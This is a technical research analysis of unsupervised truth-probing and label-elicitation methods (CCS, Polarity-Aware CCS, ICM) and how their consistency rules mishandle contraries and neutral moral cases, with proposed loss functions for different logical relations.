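The next table compares four sets of outputs, on the assumption that the "Yes" and "No" outputs for each statement sum to one. It shows the two products separately.

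| Probe's verdict | s⁺ | h⁺ | Accepts both: s⁺h⁺ | Rejects both: s⁻h⁻ | CI | Coherent for contradictories? | Coherent for contraries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the safe statement only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | yes | yes |
| rejects both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 | no | yes |
| accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | no | no |
| unsure about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | yes | yes |

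The index is the same whether a model accepts both statements or rejects both. Anyone using this metric on contraries can avoid confusing the two cases by reporting the products separately and penalizing the model only for accepting both.

The index also penalises uncertainty. Multiplying the outputs gives the probability of agreeing with both statements only if the two verdicts are independent, and verdicts on opposed statements aren't. A probe that gives the safe statement 0.7 and the harmful one 0.3 is coherent, yet its index is 0.42. Among the large models' layers that distinguished harmful from safe statements at least 75% of the time, the median index was 0.41, so many of these layers may have given uncertain verdicts rather than contradictory ones.

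The other new metric, Polar Consistency, is

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Values near zero are good, and negative values are supposed to indicate contradictory beliefs. If the "Yes" and "No" outputs for each statement sum to one and the probe prefers one statement to the other, the formula simplifies to (s⁺ + h⁺ − 1)². This is the CCS consistency loss, with the safe and harmful statements as the contrast pair. The evaluation therefore requires exactly one of the two statements to be true, a requirement that training applied only to "Yes" and "No".

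This metric is also unstable when the model rejects both contraries. Suppose the safe statement gets 0.12 for "Yes" and 0.88 for "No", and the harmful one gets 0.10 and 0.90. Polar Consistency is then 0.61. If the safe statement's "No" value rises from 0.88 to 0.91, the signs disagree and the result is −0.63. If the two statements get exactly the same outputs, the signs and the metric are all zero, which counts as a perfect result.

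The researchers also measure plain accuracy, counting a pair as fully correct if the safe statement scores above 0.5 and the harmful one below. A probe that rejects both statements gets half of the pair right. The main comparison leaves out results with accuracy below 62.5%, so a model that coherently rejected both in most pairs would probably not appear in it.

### Does the probe track belief or harmfulness?

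In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the type of pair made little difference. The average gap between negated and rephrased pairs was 0.030 for Polar Consistency and 0.073 for the Contradiction Index. Replacing "not" with "ttt" made a much larger difference, with gaps of 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that their metrics are robust to rephrasing but sensitive to real negation, and that the probes therefore reflect what the models believe.

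The small gap is limited evidence that contraries do no harm in practice. They may well do little harm in this data, because the researchers wrote almost every pair to include a statement that most current models would accept, so pairs with two rejected statements should be rare. The comparison is also weak because it appears to be between the negation dataset and the mixed one, which has negated pairs of its own. Four of the five sample pairs printed from the mixed dataset are negated.

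The probe might track harmfulness, which would also explain both gaps. "Women are too emotional to lead" is harmful when followed by "Yes" and harmless when followed by "No". The reverse is true of "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A direction that encodes the harmfulness of the whole text would give opposite outputs on every training pair, as CCS requires, and would perfectly separate harmful from safe statements. It would also do equally well on negated and rephrased pairs, since both kinds contrast something harmful with something safe.

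The control doesn't rule this out, because removing "not" changes how harmful a sentence is as well as what it claims. If the model ignores "ttt", then "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" becomes a safe statement, but the dataset still labels it harmful. Its partner, "Women excel in leadership roles", is unchanged. A probe for harmfulness would now accept both, and the Contradiction Index would rise just as it would for a probe that reads beliefs. (Only about half the statements in the negation dataset contain "not", so the other half are the same in the control.)

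Two other results in the study are easier to explain if the probe tracks harmfulness rather than truth. Among the small models, those with extra training in detecting hate speech or avoiding toxic language did better on the metrics. Such training should sharpen a model's representation of harmful language but would not obviously improve its representation of truth. One of these models, a large DeBERTa tuned on hate speech, separated harmful from safe statements well, and its metrics hardly changed when the researchers replaced "not" with other tokens. The metrics should have worsened more if the probe relied on negation.

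Toxicity can displace the feature that a method is supposed to find. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on whether online comments were sexually explicit. Nearly every method, including CCS, produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. We think harmfulness explains the results of Polarity-Aware CCS at least as well as belief does. Telling the two apart would require unflattering statements that are true and flattering ones that are false, such as "Women have led every country in the world".

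### How ICM labels a dataset

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to train models on tasks that people can't label reliably. ICM uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "True" and "False" after a claim, not the model's activations. Like CCS, it relies on rules about which statements can be true together.

ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest two-part score. The first part is mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM hides the label of one claim, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the log probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the results. The total is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness.

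Labelling everything "True" would also make each label easy to predict. The second part of the score therefore subtracts a penalty for pairs of labels that break a rule of logic. The full score is

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

where α sets the balance and usually starts at 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

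1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to a labelled claim, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, it tries every permitted combination of labels for the two clashing claims and keeps the combination with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls from 10 towards 0.01, so the search becomes stricter over time.

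Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Because the search can return to claims it has already labelled, it can correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on GSM8K (solutions to school maths problems), TruthfulQA (answers to questions that invite common misconceptions) and Alpaca (pairs of chatbot responses, judged on which is more helpful and harmless). Models trained on ICM's labels reached 77.0%, 90.9% and 68.0% accuracy. Training on correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0% on the first two, and training on ordinary human labels gave 65.5% on Alpaca. CCS reached 67.0%, 63.0% and 53.0%, even with the best layer chosen for each dataset.

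ICM can only find concepts that are already salient in the model. The researchers demonstrated this by counting a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

### Two rules under one name

Wen and colleagues' rule for maths and TruthfulQA is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. This rule suits contraries because it allows both statements to be false. Two wrong solutions to a maths problem can both be labelled "False", and so could "taking the stairs was good" and "taking the stairs was bad".

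The main text gives a similar rule for comparisons: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. An appendix applies this rule to four claims. Two compare lying with honesty ("lying is more harmless than honesty" and the reverse), and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The appendix states that because the claims in each pair cannot both be true, their labels must differ. That doesn't follow, since both claims are false when the two things are equally harmless.

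The example doesn't show the problem because lying and honesty are clearly not equally harmless. A better test is "Taking the stairs is more harmless than humming on a bus" and its reverse. If the two acts are equally harmless, both claims are false, but the stronger rule still makes ICM label one of them "True". The mistake can spread because that label is included as an example when the model labels other claims.

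The difference between the rules also affects an experiment that removed the consistency penalty. Without the penalty, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. The researchers conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that consistency mainly keeps the search from ending this way.

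The weaker rule forbids labelling every comparison "True" but allows labelling every comparison "False", so the penalty that worked on Alpaca must have been the stronger rule or something close to it. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same datasets and describes the stronger rule for Alpaca, in which one comparison in each pair gets "True" and the other gets "False". A version of ICM that allowed ties would need some other protection against labelling everything "False".

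The original experiments used yet another rule on TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues report that it took consistency from the correct labels, so two answers to the same question had to share a label if they were both right or both wrong, and to have different labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The stated rule would allow at most one of these to be labelled "True". The rule in use requires all four to be labelled "True" or all four "False". Since four different cities can't all be the biggest, this practically reveals that all four are wrong. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore probably overstates what ICM can do without labels.

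### ICM on moral benchmarks

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. They used four models with no training after pretraining: Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They hypothesized that such models already have some capacity for moral reasoning, which ICM could bring out without moral teaching.

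One benchmark was Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. On a random sample of 2,024 items, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Chat versions of the models matched the human labels less often when asked directly.

They also used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate tasks for different moral frameworks. The table shows some of the results alongside those of the same model answering without examples.

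| Task | Model | Without ICM | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The task's format may also contribute, because this is the only one of the four ETHICS tasks that compares two situations. In one example, a little brother giggles during an afternoon of hide-and-seek in one situation, and the game tires him out enough to nap in the other. The question in the prompt is which situation is more "useful", but the claim to be judged is that one is more "pleasant". Many people would call that a tie or refuse to choose. In the original ICM study, removing the consistency penalty also hurt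 results most on comparisons, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't report whether each comparison appeared alongside its reverse.

The consistency rule probably had almost no effect on the Norm Bank result. The collection contains logically paired statements, but a random sample rarely includes both halves of a pair. Even if the yes/no part held only a quarter of the 1.7 million judgements, a sample of 2,024 would contain about five complete pairs. Mutual predictability must therefore have produced nearly all of the 81%, so the result is little evidence of whether a consistency rule suits moral language.

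#### Rights statements

The third benchmark combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model makes an error when it fails to affirm the right. The average error rate was 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for the chat models and 4.1% with ICM. The researchers interpret the drop as a reduction in social bias.

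We are less sure, for two reasons. First, the expected label for each right is the same for all 213 groups, so a method based on finding mutually predictable labels has an advantage whether or not it treats the groups fairly. Second, many of the sentences can be read as descriptions of the world as it is. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" is true as a moral claim but doubtful as a description of what the law allows. The test counts a model as biased if it gives the descriptive answer. All models had much lower error rates when the sentences used "should have the right", which suggests that this ambiguity accounts for some of the errors.

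### Where the neutral cases went

Norm Bank does have a middle category. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), its possible labels are good or agree (1), neutral (0) and bad or disagree (−1). Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, compiled it to train Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements. Delphi's output is "expected" for wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party and "okay" for ignoring the boss's call during a meeting.

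Delphi's accuracy depends heavily on how neutral judgements are counted. It was 80.4% with three classes and 94.5% when neutral judgements (called "discretionary" in Delphi) counted as good. If the two figures cover the same items, about 70% of Delphi's mistakes with three classes were confusions between "good" and "neutral".

In the ICM study, Alizadeh and colleagues used only Norm Bank's yes/no task, with the labels "True" and "False" and no neutral label. They don't say whether neutral judgements were left out of the task or included under one of the two labels.

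The way such claims are written can also keep neutral cases out of the data. The study's example is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which is false. Suppose Norm Bank's builders started from the judgement that quitting without notice is rude and swapped in the opposite word to create a false claim. The label is correct, because a rude act can't be polite. If every pair started from an act that somebody had judged to be polite or rude, the data would include no neutral acts, such as humming on a bus, and the two contraries would behave like contradictories, as with the film reviews in the original CCS tests.

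ETHICS explicitly filters its items, keeping only those on which enough annotators agreed, for example four out of five. This removes borderline cases and acts that some people call good and others call bad, but not necessarily acts that everyone considers neutral. In the commonsense task, the claim is "What I did was clearly wrong", so taking the stairs and returning a lost wallet are both labelled "False". The claim and its negation are contradictories, which is good practice, but 86% accuracy on this task doesn't show that a model can tell a neutral act from a good one.

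Norm Bank includes short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so good results on both benchmarks are not fully independent evidence. Norm Bank also contains judgements that are not moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points to Delphi's verdicts that it is "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Some of the 81% may therefore reflect knowledge of health or custom.

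### Replications and what they imply for moral claims

The main follow-up to ICM, by Shrivastava and colleagues, covers its original datasets and not the moral ones. They ran the official code with settings that the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On a task of guessing bloggers' gender, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires the correct labels.

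They also found that much simpler methods do almost as well as the published ICM results. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between answering without examples and answering with many correctly labelled ones, because the model can learn the format of the task even from wrong labels. A method that fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, and made them logically consistent between rounds, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Consistency was one of the two most useful components in these tests, so it may matter more than the original study suggested.

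Alizadeh and colleagues did not test random labels on their moral benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality could come partly from learning the format, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of it reflects moral knowledge that ICM brought out.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that such methods work because pretraining supplies the missing supervision. On their account, the model has absorbed patterns from human text, and searching for coherent answers selects the ones that fit those patterns best. They prove a version of this for a close relative of ICM, and predict success when the patterns match the process that produced the correct answers. Norm Bank's answers are what crowdworkers said about everyday situations, and pretraining text contains many similar statements. The theory therefore predicts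 high accuracy on Norm Bank whether or not the crowdworkers were right.

Their framework also has the model choose exactly one of several mutually exclusive answers to each question. This is harmless if "neither" is an option, but if the only options are "good" and "bad", the framework treats contraries as contradictories, as CCS does.

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when a claim may have no objective answer. They mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and wanted high or low scores for the maths and middling scores for the politics. Instead of using ICM itself, they fed answers back as examples, which takes less compute. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from within the maths items, where 50% would mean that the two kinds of claim had identical scores. Every method that lacked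 correct labels for these items, including CCS, stayed below 60%.

The low figure for the method that fed answers back reflects confident scores on political claims, whereas the figure for CCS is low because the probe mostly learned to tell which dataset an item came from. Whether confidence about a political claim is a mistake depends on whether such claims can be true, and cognitivists and early expressivists disagree about that. But the test shows that a confident score from these methods is not evidence that a claim has a definite answer.

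## Writing an objective for each logical relation

Both published applications applied a rule for contradictories to some pairs that are contraries. The simplest fix is to keep the CCS loss and train only on contradictories. Adding the prefix "It is not the case that" to a statement reliably produces its contradictory. "Taking the stairs was good" and "It is not the case that taking the stairs was good" have opposite truth values whether the act is good, bad or neutral. The prefix also works for obligations and generics, where an ordinary "not" often produces a contrary.

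A builder can then handle neutral acts by training on pairs for "good" and pairs for "bad", because a neutral act gets a low prediction for both. Mean-centring does no harm either. If a share *r* of the acts are good and the truth direction scores true statements +1 and false ones −1, the centred difference within a pair is 4(1 − *r*) for good acts and −4*r* for the rest, so the signs are right for every *r* strictly between 0 and 1.

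People rarely write "It is not the case that" outside logic textbooks, so a direction found with such sentences may not generalize to ordinary moral language. Using these sentences also makes the results depend on how well the model handles negation.

Small models often handle negation badly. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A word that fits after "A golden retriever is a" should not fit after "A golden retriever is not a", and vice versa. The models satisfied this rule better than chance on only 16% to 23% of the examples. The test uses next-word predictions, so a true but unlikely word can count against a model.

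Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked instruction-tuned models for the probability of a statement and of its negation. In an English true/false format, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by a median of 0.33 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost 0 in the 3B version and 0.21 in the 7B version. Across negations and paraphrases, the 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, where it was uncertain. Models may also be less coherent about contested value judgements.

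The largest models do better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they almost always passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to one. All these results are about models' answers, and a model can process a negation correctly in its activations but still answer wrongly. People building probes should first test their own model on factual negations.

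### A loss for each relation

A probe can also use information from pairs that are not contradictories if the loss fits the logical relation between the statements. Here, p is the probe's output on statement A and q is its output on statement B.

| Relation | Example | What probability requires | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | good / not good | P(A) + P(B) = 1 | (p + q − 1)² |
| Contraries | good / bad | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 | max(0, p + q − 1)² |
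| Subcontraries | not good / not bad | P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1 | max(0, 1 − p − q)² |
| A entails B | excellent / good | P(A) ≤ P(B) | max(0, p − q)² |

As shown earlier, the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true add up to at most 1. If A and B can't both be false, their negations can't both be true, so (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)) is at most 1, and therefore P(A) + P(B) is at least 1. Contradictories meet both conditions, so their probabilities add up to exactly 1. If A entails B, B is true in every situation where A is, so B is at least as probable as A.

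The relation alone implies no stronger constraint. Dragonevskiy uses Bruno de Finetti's result that probabilities are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of possible truth assignments. For contraries, the possible assignments are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages fill the triangle where p + q ≤ 1. Each loss in the table is zero on the coherent region for its relation and positive everywhere else.

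Suppose a probe outputs 0.7 for "the act was good" and 0.6 for "the act was bad". Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay 1.30 for two bets, each returning 1 if its statement is true. At most one statement can be true, so they would lose at least 0.30. The nearest coherent outputs are 0.55 and 0.45. Moving to them lowers the total squared error from 0.85 to 0.505 if the act is neutral, from 0.45 to 0.405 if it is good, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is bad. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that such a correction always reduces error.

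The proof assumes that the pair has been correctly classified as contrary or contradictory. If a probe outputs 0.1 for both statements about a neutral act and we treat them as contradictories, the correction moves both outputs to 0.5 and raises the total squared error from 0.02 to 0.5.

#### What is old and what is new

The loss for contradictories is the CCS consistency loss. The others have close relatives in earlier work on combining logic with machine learning:

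- *Contraries.* *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) writes mutual exclusion as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and penalises broken inequalities by the size of the violation or its square. In the logic it uses, where truth comes in degrees, max(0, p + q − 1) is the degree to which "A and B" is true.
- *Entailment.* Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, use max(0, p − q) without the square, for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.
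- *Different terms for different relations.* *LogiCoL* (2025) trains a search system with one term for queries that exclude each other and another for queries where one is a special case of the other.

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) gives a general method for turning logical statements into losses. Burns and colleagues suggest additional consistency constraints as a possible improvement to CCS. We propose using the last three losses in the table to train a truth probe without labels, but this is untested.

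Squaring the penalties balances conflicting evidence. In an example from *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, evidence favors values of at least 0.9 and 0.6 for two mutually exclusive statements. Every compromise from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) is equally good until the penalties are squared, which makes (0.65, 0.35) the only best answer.

The main alternative is the semantic loss from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, calculated as if the outputs were independent. For contraries that is −log(1 − pq), which is 0.29 when both outputs are 0.5. Those outputs are coherent and can mean that the probe can't tell whether an act is good or bad. The semantic loss and the Contradiction Index both penalise this uncertainty, but the losses in the table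 do not.

#### Weak rules teach less

Richardson and colleagues measure how informative a rule is by how rarely random truth values would satisfy it. The "exactly one" rule excludes two of the four truth assignments and carries 1 bit. Entailment excludes one and carries 0.415 bits. The same calculation gives 0.415 bits for contraries and subcontraries.

The stronger rule is easy to misapply because it can hold for one subject and fail for another. Richardson and colleagues apply "exactly one" to "a golden retriever is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a reptile". That is correct for golden retrievers, but a goldfish is neither a mammal nor a reptile, so only the weaker rule would hold there.

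Weak rules may also have little effect on training. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) added a semantic loss to ordinary training with labels. The average gain in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was at most 0.02. The gains came mainly from the most tightly constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

Probes don't automatically satisfy inequalities of this kind. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked four such inequalities on probes that divide probability between "true", "false" and "neither". At most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject. But the tolerance was one part in a hundred million, so even a trivial excess counted as a failure, and the average size of the violations is more useful than a count.

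### The probe that calls everything false

The contrary loss is zero whenever the outputs add up to one or less, so a probe that outputs 0 for every statement has no loss. Such a probe can ignore the activations and rely on a very negative constant b. In the original objective, only the consistency loss prevented this solution, and the contrary loss replaces that term. The subcontrary loss instead allows a probe that outputs 1 for every statement, and the entailment loss allows both solutions.

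People who train networks on logical rules have met the same difficulty. Minervini and Riedel note that their entailment loss reaches its minimum when the premise is false. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency "implication bias" and show it in a small experiment. Their data had four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, and the training labels covered only the shapes. One rule was that every blue point is a circle. The initial model predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the rule it never called anything blue. Most of the points were neither blue nor circles, and each of these pushed the model slightly towards making the premise false.

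He and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring small losses or shrinking them, as squaring does. A loss that becomes zero once the rule holds also helps. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that the unsquared form of our entailment loss lowers the premise's score and raises the conclusion's only until the premise no longer scores higher. But these changes only weaken the push, and a probe that labels every statement false still has zero loss.

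#### Adding known facts

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained a model with 770 million parameters on statements about animals and plants, about 90% of which were false. After ordinary fine-tuning on the statements that served as premises, the model called almost everything false. It scored 0.72 for logical consistency but 0.03 on F1. Their own loss accepts every truth assignment that a rule allows, so they built the known facts into the rules. With this loss, consistency rose to 0.99 and F1 to 0.96.

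Dragonevskiy saw similar failures when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B to be coherent across negations and rewordings. In two of four runs, the outputs stopped tracking the truth, even though training also rewarded correct answers to factual questions. Some outputs settled at 0.5 for every statement, while others were extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the facts. Eight of ten runs stayed stable after adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements known to be true or false. The same settings worked less well at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed.

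A moral probe could use non-moral facts such as "cats are mammals" for this purpose, so nobody would have to label a moral statement. This would work only to the extent that the model represents moral and non-moral truth along the same direction.

#### Adding contradictories or a triple

One of the two remedies that need no labels is to train on contradictory pairs as well as contrary ones. A probe that assigns probability 0 to every statement then has a CCS loss of 1 on each contradictory pair.

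The other is to add a third statement, "X was neither good nor bad", and require the three outputs to add up to one:

(p_good + p_neither + p_bad − 1)²

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* builds the same "exactly one" rule by combining "not both" for every pair with "at least one" for the whole set. Outputs can't be negative, so any three that sum to one also satisfy the inequality for contraries.

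A probe that outputs ⅓ for every statement also satisfies the triple's consistency condition, so the objective needs a confidence loss. A natural extension of the CCS confidence loss is the sum of the squares of the two smaller outputs. The best constant probe then outputs 3/11 for every statement and has a total loss of 2/11, or about 0.18.

### Mean-centring moves the zero point

Centring each side separately removes the difference in wording, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes as the most salient difference, and also any difference in how often the two sides are true. CCS can tolerate centring because it reaches a verdict by comparing two texts, but the inequalities depend on the level of each output.

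Take ten films, of which one is excellent (and therefore good), four are good but not excellent and five are not good. Along a perfect truth direction, the "excellent" statements average −0.8 and the "good" statements average 0. These are the scores after centring:

| Films | "It was excellent" | "It was good" | Is p ≤ q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 excellent | 1.8 | 1 | no |
| 4 good but not excellent | −0.2 | 1 | yes |
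| 5 not good | −0.2 | −1 | no |

The probe's outputs break the entailment rule for six of the ten films, even though its direction is exactly right. Changing b doesn't help, because it moves both outputs the same way. Giving each kind of statement its own constant would let a probe output 0 for every "excellent" and 1 for every "good" without using the activations.

We suggest centring over a pool that contains every statement and its negation. Each appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in Polarity-Aware CCS. The builder subtracts the "Yes" average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" average from the "No" texts. Exactly half the statements in the pool are true, however rare good acts are, so truth cancels out of both averages and zero stays midway between true and false. The CCS loss then applies to each statement's "Yes" and "No" texts, and the inequalities apply to the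 resulting predictions for different statements.

Another reason to apply the inequalities to predictions rather than single outputs is that a prediction based on both "Yes" and "No" doesn't depend on the line where the CCS probe outputs 0.5. Fry and colleagues plotted activations from a model called T5-base and found that this line did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

Pooling also has the drawback that it no longer removes a feature that encodes whether the answer is "No" to a plain statement or "Yes" to a negated one. A probe using that feature would classify every plain statement as false and every negated one as true, with no CCS loss. The triple would reveal this error because the probe would classify "good", "neither" and "bad" all as false, provided the builder writes "neither" as a plain statement ("X was morally neutral").

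### The ten acts again

The earlier example had three good acts, four neutral ones and three bad ones. The next table gives each probe's average loss under three objectives, each of which includes a confidence loss. As before, the calculation ignores centring and lets outputs reach exactly 0 and 1.

| Probe | CCS loss | Contrary loss | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearer pole | 0 | 0 | 0 |
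| Everything false | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |

With the triple, the truthful probe's loss falls from 0.4 to zero. The nearer-pole probe, which classifies taking the stairs as either good or bad and every "neither" statement as false, still has zero loss, so the triple allows the truthful answers but doesn't favor them over the nearer-pole probe's.

The triple loss has more perfect solutions than the CCS loss, which had 1,024, none of them correct. The triple loss is zero for all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to sort the ten acts into three groups, and one of those sortings is correct.

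The change also does not separate truth from valence. If we multiply the valence direction's centred scores from the earlier example by 20 and subtract 10, the sigmoid returns almost exactly (1, 0) for good acts, (0, 0) for neutral ones and (0, 1) for bad ones. The probe would classify every act correctly using only valence.

The choice of loss may also matter less than the choice of pairs. Across five datasets and the activations of four models, Fry and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71% accuracy, while five other objectives that used the same contrast pairs averaged 72% to 76%, though the best of them had a setting chosen with labels. Even random directions averaged 64%. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that the consistency loss may not be very important. We therefore expect the new losses to help mainly with neutral cases, where the old loss penalised correct answers, and not to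 improve accuracy on clear cases.

### Which end means "true"

A probe trained with CCS separates statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Negating the direction and the constant turns every output p into 1 − p, which leaves the CCS loss unchanged if the outputs of each pair add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues call the task of choosing between the two readings "truth-disambiguation".

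#### Conjunctions

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell which group is true without labels. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "salmon are mammals" in different groups, then one statement is true and the other false, whichever group is the true one. "Cats are mammals and salmon are mammals" must then be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The group that contains the "and" sentences is therefore the false one.

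The builder has to centre these sentences together with others. If they formed their own dataset, every "and" sentence would be false, so centring would remove the signal the method depends on.

The proposal also assumes that a probe trained on simple statements works on compound ones. An experiment tested this with about 500 CCS probes on sentences that joined two answers to a TruthfulQA question with "and" or "or". The table gives the average accuracy of probes trained on single answers and of random probes.

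| Test sentences | Llama 2 70B: CCS | Llama 2 70B: random | Llama 3 70B: CCS | Llama 3 70B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| two answers joined by "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| two answers joined by "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Probes trained with labels reached about 97% on all three kinds of sentence, so the activations contain the information. CCS recovers some of it for "and" sentences but little for "or" sentences. The weak result for "or" may be due to ambiguity, since some people take "A or B" to mean that only one is true. This ambiguity doesn't affect Burns and colleagues' proposal, because exactly one of its two statements is true.

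An accuracy of 75% on "and" sentences would be enough, because a majority vote over many of them only has to decide which end of the probe means "true". But the random probes scored well above 50%, which suggests that the experimenter chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on each test set. If so, the figures don't show whether the same end means "true" for both simple and compound statements, as the proposal requires.

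#### Contraries with neutral cases

Contraries offer another way to distinguish a truthful probe from its reversal. A truthful probe outputs (0, 0) for "taking the stairs was good" and "taking the stairs was bad", and the reversed probe outputs (1, 1). The contrary loss is 0 for the truthful probe and 1 for the reversed one, and the averages over the ten acts are 0 and 0.4. The original CCS loss is also lower for the truthful probe on this pair, at 1 against 2, but on clear pairs it is the same for both probes.

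Swapping a probe's true and false ends also swaps the rules for contraries and subcontraries, and reverses the direction of an entailment. Any of these three relations can therefore be used to identify the true end. Contradictories can't, because their rule stays the same after the swap. Mistaking subcontraries for contraries would lead to choosing the wrong end as true.

The argument requires the probe to reject both statements about neutral acts, because a nearer-pole probe has no contrary loss in either direction. It also requires a correct zero point. Suppose we centre each side separately, set b to 0 and use the centred truth scores unchanged. For the ten acts, the average contrary loss is 0.015 for the truthful probe and 0.034 for its reverse, so the test still works. But if 79% of acts are neutral, the share estimated earlier from *EMONA*, and the rest are evenly divided between good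 and bad, the losses are 0.019 and 0.009, and the test selects the reversed probe. Centring over statements and their negations avoids this error.

Contraries test the moral statements themselves. Labelling one fact, such as "cats are mammals", would be easier, but the answer it gives may not hold for moral statements, because the direction that separates true from false can reverse even within a conversation.

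## Replacing the true-or-false probe with a ranking or a three-way probe

The objectives so far all train a probe to sort statements into true and false. A ranking probe instead scores how good each act is compared with other acts, so a neutral act ranks between good and bad ones. A three-way probe still sorts statements by truth but adds a class called "neither". Despite the name, statements about neutral acts usually don't belong in that class.

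### Ranking acts without labels

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to rank lists of items, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. They call the method Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR).

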